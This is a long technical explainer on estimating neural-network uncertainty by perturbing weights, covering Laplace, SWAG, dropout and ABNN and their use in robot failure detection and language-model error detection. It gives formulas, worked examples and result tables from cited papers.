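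The results suggest that last-layer Laplace works largely by lowering confidence. On out-of-distribution inputs, it lowered the average confidence of Daxberger and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 76.1% to 69.0%, but the AUROC for detecting those inputs rose only from 92.1% to 92.2%. A version with a different curvature matrix lowered confidence to 55.7% and raised the AUROC to 92.4%. Deep ensembles had an average confidence of 65.4% and an AUROC of 94.0%.

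Laplace needs no retraining, but computing the curvature takes a pass over the training data, which someone who has downloaded only the weights may not have. Software now handles most of the other work. Daxberger and colleagues' package runs in PyTorch, and *laplax* (2025) runs in JAX, another programming framework. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) shows that the shortcuts are not always necessary. Antorán Cabiscol applied a linearised Laplace approximation to ResNet-50 on ImageNet without assuming that any of the weights were independent, and drew the samples by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, to avoid inverting the curvature matrix.

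### SWAG: noise from the training path

Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples, so they keep fluctuating even after the loss levels off. They move further in flat directions, where the slope pulling them back is weak. SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian), by Maddox and colleagues, estimates the weights' covariance from this movement.

1. Start from a trained network and continue training at a constant, fairly high learning rate (step size).
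2. Record the weights at regular intervals, for example once per pass through the data. Keep a running mean of the weights, a running mean of their squares, and the last K deviations from the running mean.
3. Compute each weight's variance as the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean. These variances form the diagonal matrix Σ_diag. Put the K deviations side by side as the columns of a matrix D̂.
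4. Draw copies as w = w̄ + Σ_diag^½ z₁/√2 + D̂z₂/√(2(K − 1)), where w̄ is the mean of the recorded weights and z₁ and z₂ contain independent standard normal numbers.

The z₁ term moves each weight separately, while the z₂ term moves weights together in the combinations that occurred during training. The z₂ term is called low-rank because it covers at most K directions. Each term contributes half of the covariance because both include the variance of the weights.

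A finished checkpoint records only one point on the training path, so the user needs either saved weights from late in training or the training data, the loss function and the time to train further. *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023) lists as an advantage that SWAG can start from any pre-trained network, but this still requires more training. For ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues trained downloaded networks for ten more passes through the data and recorded the weights four times per pass. SWAG stores K + 2 sets of weights, about 2.2 GB for ResNet-50 with K = 20.

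Many image classifiers also contain batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer using averages stored during training. Changing the weights makes those averages wrong, so the user has to recompute them for every noisy copy of the network. Maddox and colleagues recomputed them using a tenth of the ImageNet training data. They tested the networks with and without this step and found that it made a significant difference to the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

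SWAG also centres its noise on the average of the weights along the training path, rather than on the base network's weights, so even a copy with no noise can give different answers from the base network.

It is unclear how closely the path follows the posterior. In theory the two match if the random part of the gradient has a constant distribution, the loss is bowl-shaped and the learning rate has the right value. Maddox and colleagues found that deep networks do not meet all of these conditions. The negative curvature of −272 rules out a simple bowl, and the learning rate that the theory recommended was about ten times too large to use. Plots of the loss were more encouraging, because the loss rose most slowly in the directions in which the weights had moved furthest. However, this pattern holds within the few directions that the path covers, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate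 the variance in a random direction, which hardly overlaps with the path.

Maddox and colleagues measured the ECE of several methods on CIFAR-100:

| ECE (%) on CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | SWAG | SWAG, diagonal only | KFAC Laplace | Averaged weights with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18.7 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| PreResNet-164 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| WideResNet-28×10 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

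SWAG greatly improved on ordinary training but had the lowest ECE for only one of the three networks. It did better on NLL. For PreResNet-164, its NLL was 0.660, between those of an ensemble of three separately trained networks (0.692) and an ensemble of five (0.648). When Maddox and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on similar classes from another collection of photographs, temperature scaling was less useful, but SWAG still improved calibration.

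The SWAG experiments used 30 copies for most predictions. About three copies were enough to match the NLL of the averaged weights, but accuracy did not level off until around 30 copies. The learning rate also affects the width of the noise, so it is a less visible counterpart to σ.

### Dropout at test time

Dropout multiplies the output of each unit by a random factor z during training. The factor is 0 with probability p and otherwise 1/(1 − p), which keeps its average at 1. Scaling the output this way has the same effect as multiplying every weight that leaves the unit by the same z, so dropout is a form of weight noise. The variance of z is p/(1 − p), so the standard deviation of the noise is 100% of each weight's size at p = 0.5 and 33% at p = 0.1.

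Users normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani's method, leaves it on and estimates uncertainty from the variation between runs. Their justification covers networks with dropout before every weight layer. Training such a network with suitable weight decay approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, and prediction must use the same dropout as training. Many networks do not have dropout before every weight layer. Image classifiers, for example, often have it only before the last one.

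The uncertainty estimates can be poor even when the conditions hold. The thesis chapter *Uncertainty Quality* describes a network with a single number as input. If dropout acts on that input with p = 0.5, it removes the input from half of the copies, which then output zero everywhere. Another test in the chapter used dropout to fill gaps in a record of the sun's brightness. The uncertainty grew inside the gaps, as it should, but was still much too small. In a separate regression test, replacing the on-off factors with Gaussian factors of the same variance made practically no difference, so the shape of the noise may matter less than its amount and whether the network trained with it.

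Training without dropout does not push a network to become robust to it. For example, a unit may subtract a signal of 9 from a signal of 10 to get 1. If dropout removes one of the two signals, the result is 10 or −9 before rescaling. Training with dropout discourages such cancellations. If dropout is first applied after training, the copies may disagree only because of the damage it does, as they may when σ is too large.

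The method can still be useful. Mi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, added dropout to networks already trained to sharpen images or estimate distances from a photograph. They compared the variance of the outputs with the actual errors, region by region. For distances, the correlation was 0.45 with dropout added to a middle layer, and 0.22 with the dropout layer the network had been trained with, just before its final layer. For one sharpening network, the correlation was 0.73 with added dropout and 0.75 with dropout used in training.

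Mi and colleagues found that dropout generally worked well if it reduced the network's performance by less than 20%, and that middle layers usually tolerated it best. Measuring that reduction requires labelled examples. They also kept the base network's output as the prediction and used the copies only to estimate uncertainty. Their results are for regression, and they note that for classifiers the entropy of the ordinary softmax output had already outperformed Monte Carlo dropout.

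### Brief fine-tuning to fit the noise

Another option is to add noise to a finished network and then train a small part of it to cope. The Adaptable Bayesian Neural Network (ABNN, 2024), developed by Franchi and colleagues, uses the normalisation layers that most modern networks contain. Such a layer standardises a signal h, multiplies it by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β. ABNN makes the multiplier random:

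output = γ(1 + ε) · (h − mean)/(standard deviation) + β

Here ε is a standard normal random number, so the factor 1 + ε is negative about 16% of the time. Without further training, this much noise would probably ruin the predictions. Franchi and colleagues therefore train γ and β for a few more passes through the data and keep all the other weights fixed. This takes little compute because γ and β contain relatively few parameters.

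They usually train three or four versions from the same checkpoint. To stop the versions from becoming too similar, they multiply the loss for randomly chosen classes by 5 or 7, with different classes for each version. In their main tests, each prediction is the average of three noisy runs from each of three versions.

On CIFAR-100, ABNN lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 8.9% to 4.5% and its NLL from 0.905 to 0.828, while accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.8%. A deep ensemble did better, with an ECE of 2.6%, an NLL of 0.713 and an accuracy of 80.9%, but it took 6.8 hours to train, compared with 2.0 hours for ABNN, including the original training. For a wider network, ABNN had a lower NLL than the ensemble (0.734 versus 0.903). It also raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 64.2% to 78.7%. But the versions of the network that ABNN produced were less diverse than separately trained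 networks, and its results varied about five times as much from run to run as those of a single network.

Published comparisons of these methods need some caution, because each method tends to do best in its own developers' tests. On ImageNet, for instance, Franchi and colleagues report an ECE of 44.3% for Laplace on ResNet-50, compared with 12.1% for the base network and 9.65% for ABNN. Laplace's accuracy was 80.4%, so overconfidence could account for at most 19.6 points of its ECE, and the rest must be severe underconfidence. A poorly chosen prior precision could cause this. Laplace's accuracy was also 2.6 points above the base network's, which is more than I would expect noise to add, so the two may have started from different weights.

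### Which method to choose

The choice of method depends mainly on what the user has. A user with only the weights and some labelled examples can use equal noise or add dropout to a middle layer. For a user who also has the training data, last-layer Laplace is a sensible first choice because it takes little compute and runs almost as fast as the base network. SWAG and ABNN suit users who can train further and accept changes to the network.

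| Method | Access needed | Cost before use | Cost per prediction | Free settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise (PEP) | Weights, labelled validation data | About 40 runs over the validation data | 10 runs | σ, which layers get noise |
| Laplace, all weights | Weights, loss, training data | Curvature over the training data; two small matrices per layer with KFAC | One run per copy | Prior precision, type of curvature matrix |
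| Laplace, last layer | Weights, loss, training data | Curvature for one layer | About one run | Prior precision, type of curvature matrix |
| SWAG | Training data and training code, or saved weights from late in training | Extra training; K + 2 sets of weights | About 30 runs, plus updates to batch normalisation | Learning rate, K, recording interval, width of the noise |
| Dropout used in training | A network trained with dropout before every weight layer | None after training | 10 or more runs | Dropout rate, fixed before training |
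| Dropout added afterwards | One internal layer, labelled data | Tests of several layers and rates | 8 to 32 runs | Layer, dropout rate |
| ABNN | Normalisation layers, training data | A few passes of fine-tuning for each of 3 or 4 versions | About 9 runs | Number of versions, class weights, length of fine-tuning |

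## Turning perturbed copies into an error estimate

Whichever kind of noise the user chooses, the M perturbed copies produce a list of predictions. The calculation that turns this list into an error estimate depends on whether the network predicts a number, a class or a sequence.

### Regression: adding two variances

When a network predicts a number, the law of total variance adds the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty:

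total variance = average data variance + variance between the copies' predictions

The aleatoric part is the data variance, which is the scatter of the true values around a perfect prediction, and the epistemic part is the variance between copies.

Suppose five copies predict 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.0. Their mean is 2.1 and their squared deviations add up to 0.16, so the variance between copies is 0.16/4 = 0.04. If the data variance is 0.09, the total variance is 0.13 and the standard deviation is 0.36. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is about 1.4 to 2.8. The spread of the copies alone would give 1.7 to 2.5, which is too narrow for predicting a single new observation.

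Some networks have a second output that predicts the data variance for each input, and the user can average this output over the copies. On unfamiliar inputs, this prediction is an extrapolation and may be much too small. The user can instead estimate the data variance from the network's squared errors on held-out data. Those errors already include the effect of imperfect weights, so adding the variance between copies to them would count that effect twice. If the mean squared error is 0.12 and the copies' average variance on the same data is 0.03, the data variance is closer to 0.09.

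### Classification: entropy and mutual information

For a classifier, the usual measure of total uncertainty is the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the ensemble average:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The average entropy of the individual copies is the aleatoric part. The difference between the two is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is the epistemic part:

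mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

Two pairs of copies show why the average prediction is not enough:

| Probability of class 1 in each copy | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the copies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

In the top row, each copy makes a fairly confident prediction, but the predictions conflict, so more training data might resolve the disagreement. In the bottom row, every copy assigns the possible outcomes roughly equal probabilities.

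This division depends on the noise scale: increasing σ raises the mutual information, although the network knows no less than before.

Mutual information is also less independent of ordinary confidence than its definition suggests. With two classes and a small amount of noise, it is approximately the variance of p divided by 2p(1 − p). If the noise on the margin has standard deviation s, this becomes

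mutual information ≈ p(1 − p)s²/2

Like the brain-scan classifier's spread, this score ranks cases in nearly the same order as softmax confidence unless s varies a lot between inputs.

### How many copies to run

The estimated spread has an error of its own. If the copies' outputs follow a bell curve, the relative error of their estimated variance is about √(2/(M − 1)). Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so for the standard deviation it is about

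1/√(2(M − 1))

If the copies' outputs are normally distributed, the standard error of their estimated standard deviation is about 35% of its true value for 5 copies, 24% for 10 and 10% for 50. Halving this error takes roughly four times as many copies. The error is larger if a few copies give extreme outputs.

This uncertainty may have only a modest effect on the final error bar. In the regression example, the standard deviation between the five copies was 0.20, give or take 35%. Values of 0.13 and 0.27 would give total standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.40, compared with the original 0.36. The change is small because most of the variance comes from the data.

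Estimates of mutual information also tend to be too low when there are few copies. For small noise, the estimate from M copies is on average (M − 1)/M of the true value, which is half with two copies and 90% with ten.

Fewer copies may be enough if the user only needs to rank inputs. Using the same noise draws for every input helps, because an unusually large draw then tends to raise all the spreads together and affects their order less.

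### Keeping the noise fixed over a sequence

When a model produces a sequence, such as a language model writing tokens or a robot controller issuing commands, the user has to decide whether each copy keeps the same noise for the whole sequence or gets new noise at every step.

In the Bayesian account, the weights are unknown but do not change, so each draw should last for the whole sequence. Suppose copy A gives a probability of 0.9 to each of two tokens and copy B gives 0.1 to each. With fixed noise, the probability of the pair is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41. With a new draw at each token, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Redrawing loses the information that a copy that gives one token a high probability also gives the other a high probability. Fixed noise is better when each copy writes its own answer or makes its own plan, because one network then produces the whole sequence.

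Redrawing the noise is easier to defend when the user only wants a score for each token of an existing text. In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) assume a new draw at every token because they consider the fixed-noise formula incompatible with how language models generate text. This objection is weaker for a finished text, since the user can run each copy over all of it and average the probabilities.

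A similar choice is whether to use the same noise in different layers of a network. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) describes a method that adds noise to the signals inside a language model instead of to its weights. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total, so independent noise in different layers may partly cancel. The method therefore uses the same noise sample in every layer it perturbs.

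### Separating weight noise from a model's own randomness

Many generative models give varying outputs even with fixed weights. A language model usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Some robot controllers use a technique called flow matching, which gradually transforms a set of random numbers z into a plan of movement. If z and the weights both change from copy to copy, the variance of the outputs combines uncertainty about the weights with the variation caused by z.

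The fix that needs the least compute is to give every copy the same z, so that only the weights can cause a difference. But the result then depends on which z the user chose. For example, suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. A little weight noise could switch the plan for that z from left to right, even if both routes remain equally likely overall.

A more thorough method runs each copy with several values of z, averages its outputs and computes the variance between these averages. The user must then subtract the sampling variance remaining in the averages, which is 0.03 if the variance within each copy is 0.09 and each average covers three runs. For language models, the simplest solution is to write one answer and have every copy assign probabilities to that text.

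### Predicting when a robot will fail

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) applied these ideas to robots, aiming to raise an alarm before a robot failed at its task. A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images, the robot's current position and a written instruction. Lee and Har mainly tested π0.5, a model of this kind that plans by flow matching.

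1. They drew two thin matrices, A and B, of standard normal numbers for each selected weight matrix W₀, and set W = W₀ + (σ/√d)ABᵀ, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. A and B had 64 columns each, so they contained far fewer numbers than W₀.
2. They made four perturbed copies in this way and kept the noise fixed for a whole attempt at a task. The base network served as a fifth member of the group.
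3. At each planning step, all five networks received the same observation and the same z, and planned the next ten movements. Lee and Har computed the variance between the five plans for each of the seven numbers that describe a movement, and averaged these variances.
4. They averaged the last five of these scores and raised an alarm if the result exceeded a threshold. The robot always followed the base network's plan.

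The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 8σ/√d, not σ. In the part of the network that processes images and instructions, the noise went into one weight matrix in every layer except the first.

Lee and Har took the highest score from each of 50 successful attempts under familiar conditions and set the threshold at the second highest of these 50 values. This guarantees at most a 5% chance of a false alarm during a successful attempt, but only if conditions stay the same.

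The main tests used LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that vary the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings. Lee and Har ran 500 attempts in each of 12 test sets, and the robot's success rate ranged from 11% to 98%. They also tested a real arm that had learned from 50 demonstrations to put a green cup in a box. The test used a black cup, with 30 successful and 20 failed attempts.

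They compared weight noise with four alternatives. "Sampling" kept the weights fixed, used five different values of z and applied the same variance formula. Action Conditional Entropy (ACE) used the same sampled plans but measured the entropy of the hand's planned positions. PCA-KMeans measured how far the model's internal signals were from those of successful attempts. Random Network Distillation (RND) trained a small network on signals from successful attempts to imitate a random network, and treated poor imitation as a sign of unfamiliarity. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm.

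| Method | AUROC, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | AUROC, real robot | Balanced accuracy, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-KMeans | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.822 | 0.733 |
| RND | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
| ACE | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Sampling | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Weight noise | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 | 0.825 |

The comparison with sampling is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in what they vary. Weight noise had a higher AUROC than sampling in all 12 simulated test sets, which suggests it detects something that sampling does not.

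Weight noise's lead over ACE is less certain. Each method had the higher AUROC on six of the 12 test sets, and most of the difference in their averages comes from one set on which ACE did worse than chance. Without that set, the averages are 0.886 for weight noise and 0.880 for ACE.

On the real robot, RND did best. Lee and Har suggest that an unfamiliar scene may be a better sign of failure when there is only one task than when there are many. With so few attempts, the AUROC for weight noise has a standard error of about 0.06, which is as large as the lead weight noise has over sampling.

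The alarms might still be useful. In one simulated failure, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but put it where the plate had been during training. The disagreement score crossed the threshold before the attempt failed. On average, weight noise detected failures 56% of the way through an attempt and sampling detected them 49% of the way through, although these averages cover slightly different test sets.

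Using two networks instead of five lowered the average AUROC from 0.866 to 0.852. A loss this small is plausible because each score combines the variances of many planned movements, and the task only requires ranking attempts.

All the AUROC figures may be somewhat too high. Lee and Har rated each attempt by its highest score at any time, and an attempt that runs until the time limit has more chances to reach a high score than one that succeeds early. They also used labelled failures to choose σ, although the method needs no training. The best σ was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where σ = 0.3 gave an AUROC of only 0.40.

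### Finding errors in language models

In TokUR, the base model writes an answer and perturbed copies score it. Zhang and colleagues add low-rank noise to the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights between tokens. At each token, they compute the total entropy, the average entropy of the copies and the mutual information, then sum each measure over the answer.

They tested how well these sums separated wrong answers from right ones on three sets of maths problems. DeepConf and Self-Certainty, two of the methods they compared, use the model's ordinary outputs without weight noise. The AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B were:

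| Score | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH500 (competition problems) | DeepScaleR (hard problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.853 |
| Average entropy of the copies | 0.810 | 0.824 | 0.853 |
| Mutual information | 0.783 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| DeepConf | 0.833 | 0.719 | 0.731 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.806 | 0.764 | 0.767 |

TokUR did much better than the other two on the harder problems, but DeepConf did best on school arithmetic. The average entropy of the copies, which leaves out disagreement between them, worked about as well as mutual information, so disagreement does not seem to explain the gains. Adding up scores over all the tokens favours short answers, so some of the signal may come from length.

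Part of the AUROC probably comes from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. When Zhang and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty, the scores separated right from wrong answers less reliably within the harder groups.

The results for factual writing are a clearer warning that the copies can agree on inaccurate text. Zhang and colleagues generated texts with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, and kept the half with the lowest uncertainty. Across all the texts, 52.4% of the facts were correct. Selecting by the average entropy of the copies raised this to 61.5%, but selecting by mutual information, which favors texts on which the copies agree, lowered it to 45.3%.

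The score can also help choose among several answers. A one-billion-parameter Llama model solved 44.4% of the school arithmetic problems with a single answer per problem. With 16 answers per problem, it solved 50.4% when the answer was chosen by mutual information and 47.1% when it was chosen by probability. With 256 answers, the gap shrank to one percentage point.

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* combines noise inside the model with ordinary token sampling. It generates several answers and treats high entropy among them as a sign of error. This entropy measures total uncertainty without separating its two parts. The user also has to decide which answers count as the same. For example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" differ in wording but not in meaning (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*).

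Both kinds of score have trouble with errors that a model repeats confidently. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) call these stubborn hallucinations in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*. They generated five answers to each question and kept the questions where the answers agreed in meaning, whether right or wrong. They tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, its AUROC for Llama 3 8B was 0.59, not much above chance.

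The paper's own method reached 0.78. It adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. It then measures how much the noise changes the direction of the gradient of the loss for the model's own answer, and multiplies this by the size of the gradient without noise. The advantage was smaller on trivia questions with Llama 2 7B, where the method had an AUROC of 0.698 and semantic entropy had 0.687.

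Embedding noise is closely related to weight noise. If it changes the signal h entering a layer with weights W by Δh, the layer's output changes by WΔh. The weight change

ΔW = WΔh hᵀ/|h|²

has exactly the same effect on that signal. Liew and colleagues use this relation to argue that their score detects sharp minima, which they associate with memorised errors. In a separate check, they found that the largest curvature was on average 2.5 times higher for stubborn errors than for well-established facts.

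The paper acknowledges that rare facts can also lie in sharp minima, so the method may flag them as errors. Ordinary confidence may also explain part of the result, since the gradient without noise tends to be larger when the model gives its answer a lower probability. Still, the experiment suggests that noise can reveal something about an error even when it doesn't change the answer.

### What a small spread does not show

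Perturbed copies can agree because they share a mistake. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and the network has learned to recognise the grass. Its perturbed copies will rely on grass too, so they may all fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Copies will also share an error that appears consistently in the training data, such as a false claim that many documents repeat.

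The wrong type of model can also produce agreement. For example, a straight line fitted to 10,000 points that follow the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1, with measurement noise of standard deviation 0.1, is roughly y = x − 1/6. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. The standard deviation of its prediction there is only about 0.005, because so many points determine the line's slope and height. More points from the same range would make the spread even smaller without reducing the error.

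Missing information is a different problem, because weight noise cannot show that an omitted input matters. If a medical network never receives a patient's medication as an input, it has no weights for medication to perturb. Two patients with identical inputs may need different treatment, but each copy gives both the same output. At best, the output can represent this as aleatoric uncertainty. Liang and colleagues point out that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty moves when the available information changes. For example, two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate once a second is added.

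### Is uncertainty about the weights enough?

For language models, much of the uncertainty comes from the request itself. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a post announcing a postdoctoral job. The model doesn't know the intended length, tone or audience. It could get these details by asking the user, but not from better knowledge of the right weights.

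They therefore propose a wider definition, in which uncertainty is epistemic if some experiment could reduce it. The experiment might be asking for clarification, looking up a document or trying different examples in the prompt. For a request x, an answer Y and possible clarifications C, the reducible part is

H(Y | x) − average of H(Y | x, C) over C

This has the same form as the mutual information above, with clarifications in place of weights. It measures how much the answers are expected to narrow once the user clarifies the request. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that this is more useful than total uncertainty because a high value is a reason to clarify the request, whereas a high total is only a reason to reject the answer.

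There are still good reasons to measure uncertainty about the weights. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include it as one of several experiments, varying the weights to test the model and the clarifications to test the request. They also acknowledge that their approach requires someone to list possible sources of uncertainty in advance and provide alternatives for each, which can take substantial resources. Weight noise doesn't require such a list and can be used when nobody is available to clarify the request.

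The two sources can be hard to tell apart. If someone asks when "the war" ended, one perturbed copy may answer for the First World War and another for the Second. Their disagreement looks like a lack of knowledge but comes from an ambiguous question. The user can check by naming the war and running the same copies again. If the copies now agree, the clarification has removed the disagreement, although the date could still be wrong.

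## How weight noise shifts a network's average output

In most networks, the average output of the perturbed copies differs from the base network's output, even though the weight noise averages to zero. The spread does not measure this shift, because it measures only how far the copies differ from one another, and they can all differ from the base network in the same direction.

### The second-order formula

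Weight noise does not shift the average output of a network without non-linear functions if the noise on each weight is independent of the noise on the others. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers has output w₁w₂x, and its average output is still w₁w₂x however large the noise. This holds for any number of layers because the output is a straight-line function of each weight when the others stay fixed.

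Non-linear functions introduce curvature. For a smooth output f, a Taylor expansion gives

average of f(w₀ + σε) ≈ f(w₀) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

*PEP* applies the same expansion to the probability of the true answer. Here H is the Hessian of the output, not of the loss, and its trace, tr(H), is the output's Laplacian. Noise raises the average output where the output curves upwards and lowers it where the output curves downwards.

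The trace sums the curvature over every noisy weight, so many tiny contributions can add up to a meaningful shift. With σ = 0.002 and a million weights that each have a curvature of 0.01, the average output shifts by 0.02.

If the noise has covariance Σ, as in the Laplace approximation or SWAG, the shift is half the trace of HΣ. Correlated noise can shift the average even in the linear example, by x times the covariance of the two weights.

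The formula's error grows with σ⁴. For example, the function ln(1 + exp(a)), a smooth version of the ReLU, equals 0.69 at a = 0. If noise on a has a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives an average of 0.82, and the true average is 0.81. If the standard deviation is 4, the formula gives 2.69, but the true average is 1.75. The formula also fails at the kink in a ReLU, where the second derivative does not exist.

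### One ReLU unit

Suppose a unit's total input is a, and weight noise adds a disturbance to it with standard deviation s. The unit's average output is

a · Φ(a/s) + s · φ(a/s)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and φ is the height of the bell curve.

| Input without noise | Output without noise | Average output with noise | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2s | 0 | 0.008s | 0.008s |
| −s | 0 | 0.083s | 0.083s |
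| 0 | 0 | 0.399s | 0.399s |
| s | s | 1.083s | 0.083s |
| 2s | 2s | 2.008s | 0.008s |

When a unit's input would be zero without noise, the noise makes it negative in half the copies, which output zero, and positive in the other half, which pass it on. No negative outputs offset the positive ones, so the average output rises from 0 to about 0.40s, and the unit begins to contribute to the next layer. Noise never lowers a unit's average output, and it raises the average most for units near their threshold.

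When a unit's input is exactly zero, the rise is proportional to s, not s². But few network inputs put a given unit that close to its threshold. Averaged over many network inputs, the rise is about s²/2 times the density of the unit's input at zero.

*Perturb and Correct* splits the average squared change in an output into two parts:

average squared change = (average change)² + variance between copies

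For the unit at zero, the mean squared change is 0.50s², which is the sum of the squared shift, 0.16s², and the variance, 0.34s². The variance therefore does not include about a third of the mean squared change.

### Noise adds up across a wide layer

A unit in a wide layer receives noise through thousands of weights at once. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, write the resulting error as ΔW·u, the weight error times the layer's input. They study analogue chips, which store weights as electrical conductances and so add weight noise unintentionally. For n inputs of typical size 1 and independent noise, the error at one unit has standard deviation σ√n. With 4,096 inputs and σ = 0.002, similar to the values that PEP chose for image classifiers, that is

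0.002 × √4096 = 0.002 × 64 = 0.128

A silent unit at its threshold then has an average output of about 0.051. The effect on the next layer depends on how that layer combines the units. If 1,000 such units feed one unit through weights of size 1/64, they shift its input by 0.80 when the weights all have the same sign, but by only about 0.025 when the signs are random.

The effect of noise of size 0.128 depends on the size of the signal. If the 4,096 weights have random signs and a typical size of 1/64, the unit's input has a typical size of 1, so the noise is about 13% of the signal. Wider layers usually have smaller weights, so the same σ disturbs them more. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) distinguishes absolute noise, which has the same size on every weight, from relative noise, which is proportional to the weight. Relative noise of 13% on each weight would give the same ratio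 of noise to signal at any width.

In any given noisy copy of the network, part of the disturbance is the same for every input. Karfakis and Gupta split each layer's input into its average over many examples and the remainder. In ResNet-50 and the language model Qwen3-1.7B, the average accounts for between a quarter and a third of the input's squared size. ReLU outputs cannot be negative, so their average is well above zero. Multiplying the noise by the layer's average input gives each unit a fixed offset. If the total disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.128, the offset's standard deviation is about 0.064 to 0.074.

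### Through depth and residual connections

In a plain chain of layers, each layer adds its own noise to a signal that the earlier layers have already disturbed. Suppose every layer adds noise equal to a fraction r of the signal entering it, and passes earlier errors on at the same relative size. After L layers, the ratio of error to original signal is

√((1 + r²)^L − 1)

With r = 0.128, this is 0.42 after ten layers. A trained network may amplify errors more or less than it amplifies the signal. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025), which tested three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, concludes that deeper ones are likely to amplify errors.

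A residual connection adds a block's output to its input instead of replacing the input. The original signal and the earlier errors continue unchanged, and each block adds a contribution with some noise of its own. If the contributions are equal in size and unrelated, and each block again preserves the relative error of its input, the squared error ratio after L blocks is

r² · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(L + 1))

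For ten blocks and r = 0.128, the error is 18% of the signal, less than half that of the plain chain. Residual connections help less against mean shifts, because ten shifts of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 0.10, while ten random errors of that size add up to about 0.03.

Layer normalisation, common in language models, rescales the signals in a layer to mean 0 and variance 1, separately for each input. This stops noise from making the total signal ever larger, but it scales the original signal and the noise by the same factor. If the error is 42% of the signal and unrelated to it, the variance grows by a factor of 1.18, and the layer divides everything by √1.18. The original signal shrinks by about 8%, and so does the average over noisy copies. In the last layers this tends to bring the logits closer together and lower the confidence, much as a temperature above 1 does.

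### Stored batch-normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation uses a mean m and a variance v that training stored for each channel:

output = γ(h − m)/√v + β

The stored mean and variance describe the base network. In a perturbed copy, the fixed offsets and the extra output of ReLU units in earlier layers change the mean of h, and the noise also changes its variance. If the stored values are 0 and 1 but h has mean 0.3 and variance 1.2 in the copy, the layer passes on a signal with the wrong centre and scale, and the next layer adds its own mismatch.

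To recompute the statistics, the user runs each copy over a sample of training inputs, measures the mean and variance of every channel, and replaces the stored values. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) describes this procedure for analogue chips. During this run, each layer normalises with the statistics of the current batch, so later layers receive corrected signals.

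The effect can be very large. Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via Noise-Aware Normalization*, simulated noisy weights in networks trained on ImageNet and measured accuracy with the stored and the recomputed statistics:

| Noise scale | ResNet-50, stored | ResNet-50, recomputed | ResNet-101, stored | ResNet-101, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 72.9% | 74.8% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
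| 0.04 | 56.9% | 74.8% | 52.9% | 76.3% |
| 0.06 | 19.5% | 74.7% | 9.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 74.5% | 0.1% | 75.9% |

The deeper network failed sooner, but this noise did not have mean zero. At a scale of 0.10, it multiplied the weights by about 1.10, with small random variations. If every weight feeding a channel grows by 10%, the channel's mean and standard deviation also grow by 10%, and recomputing the statistics cancels the change exactly. The near-complete recovery therefore comes mostly from undoing a uniform change of scale.

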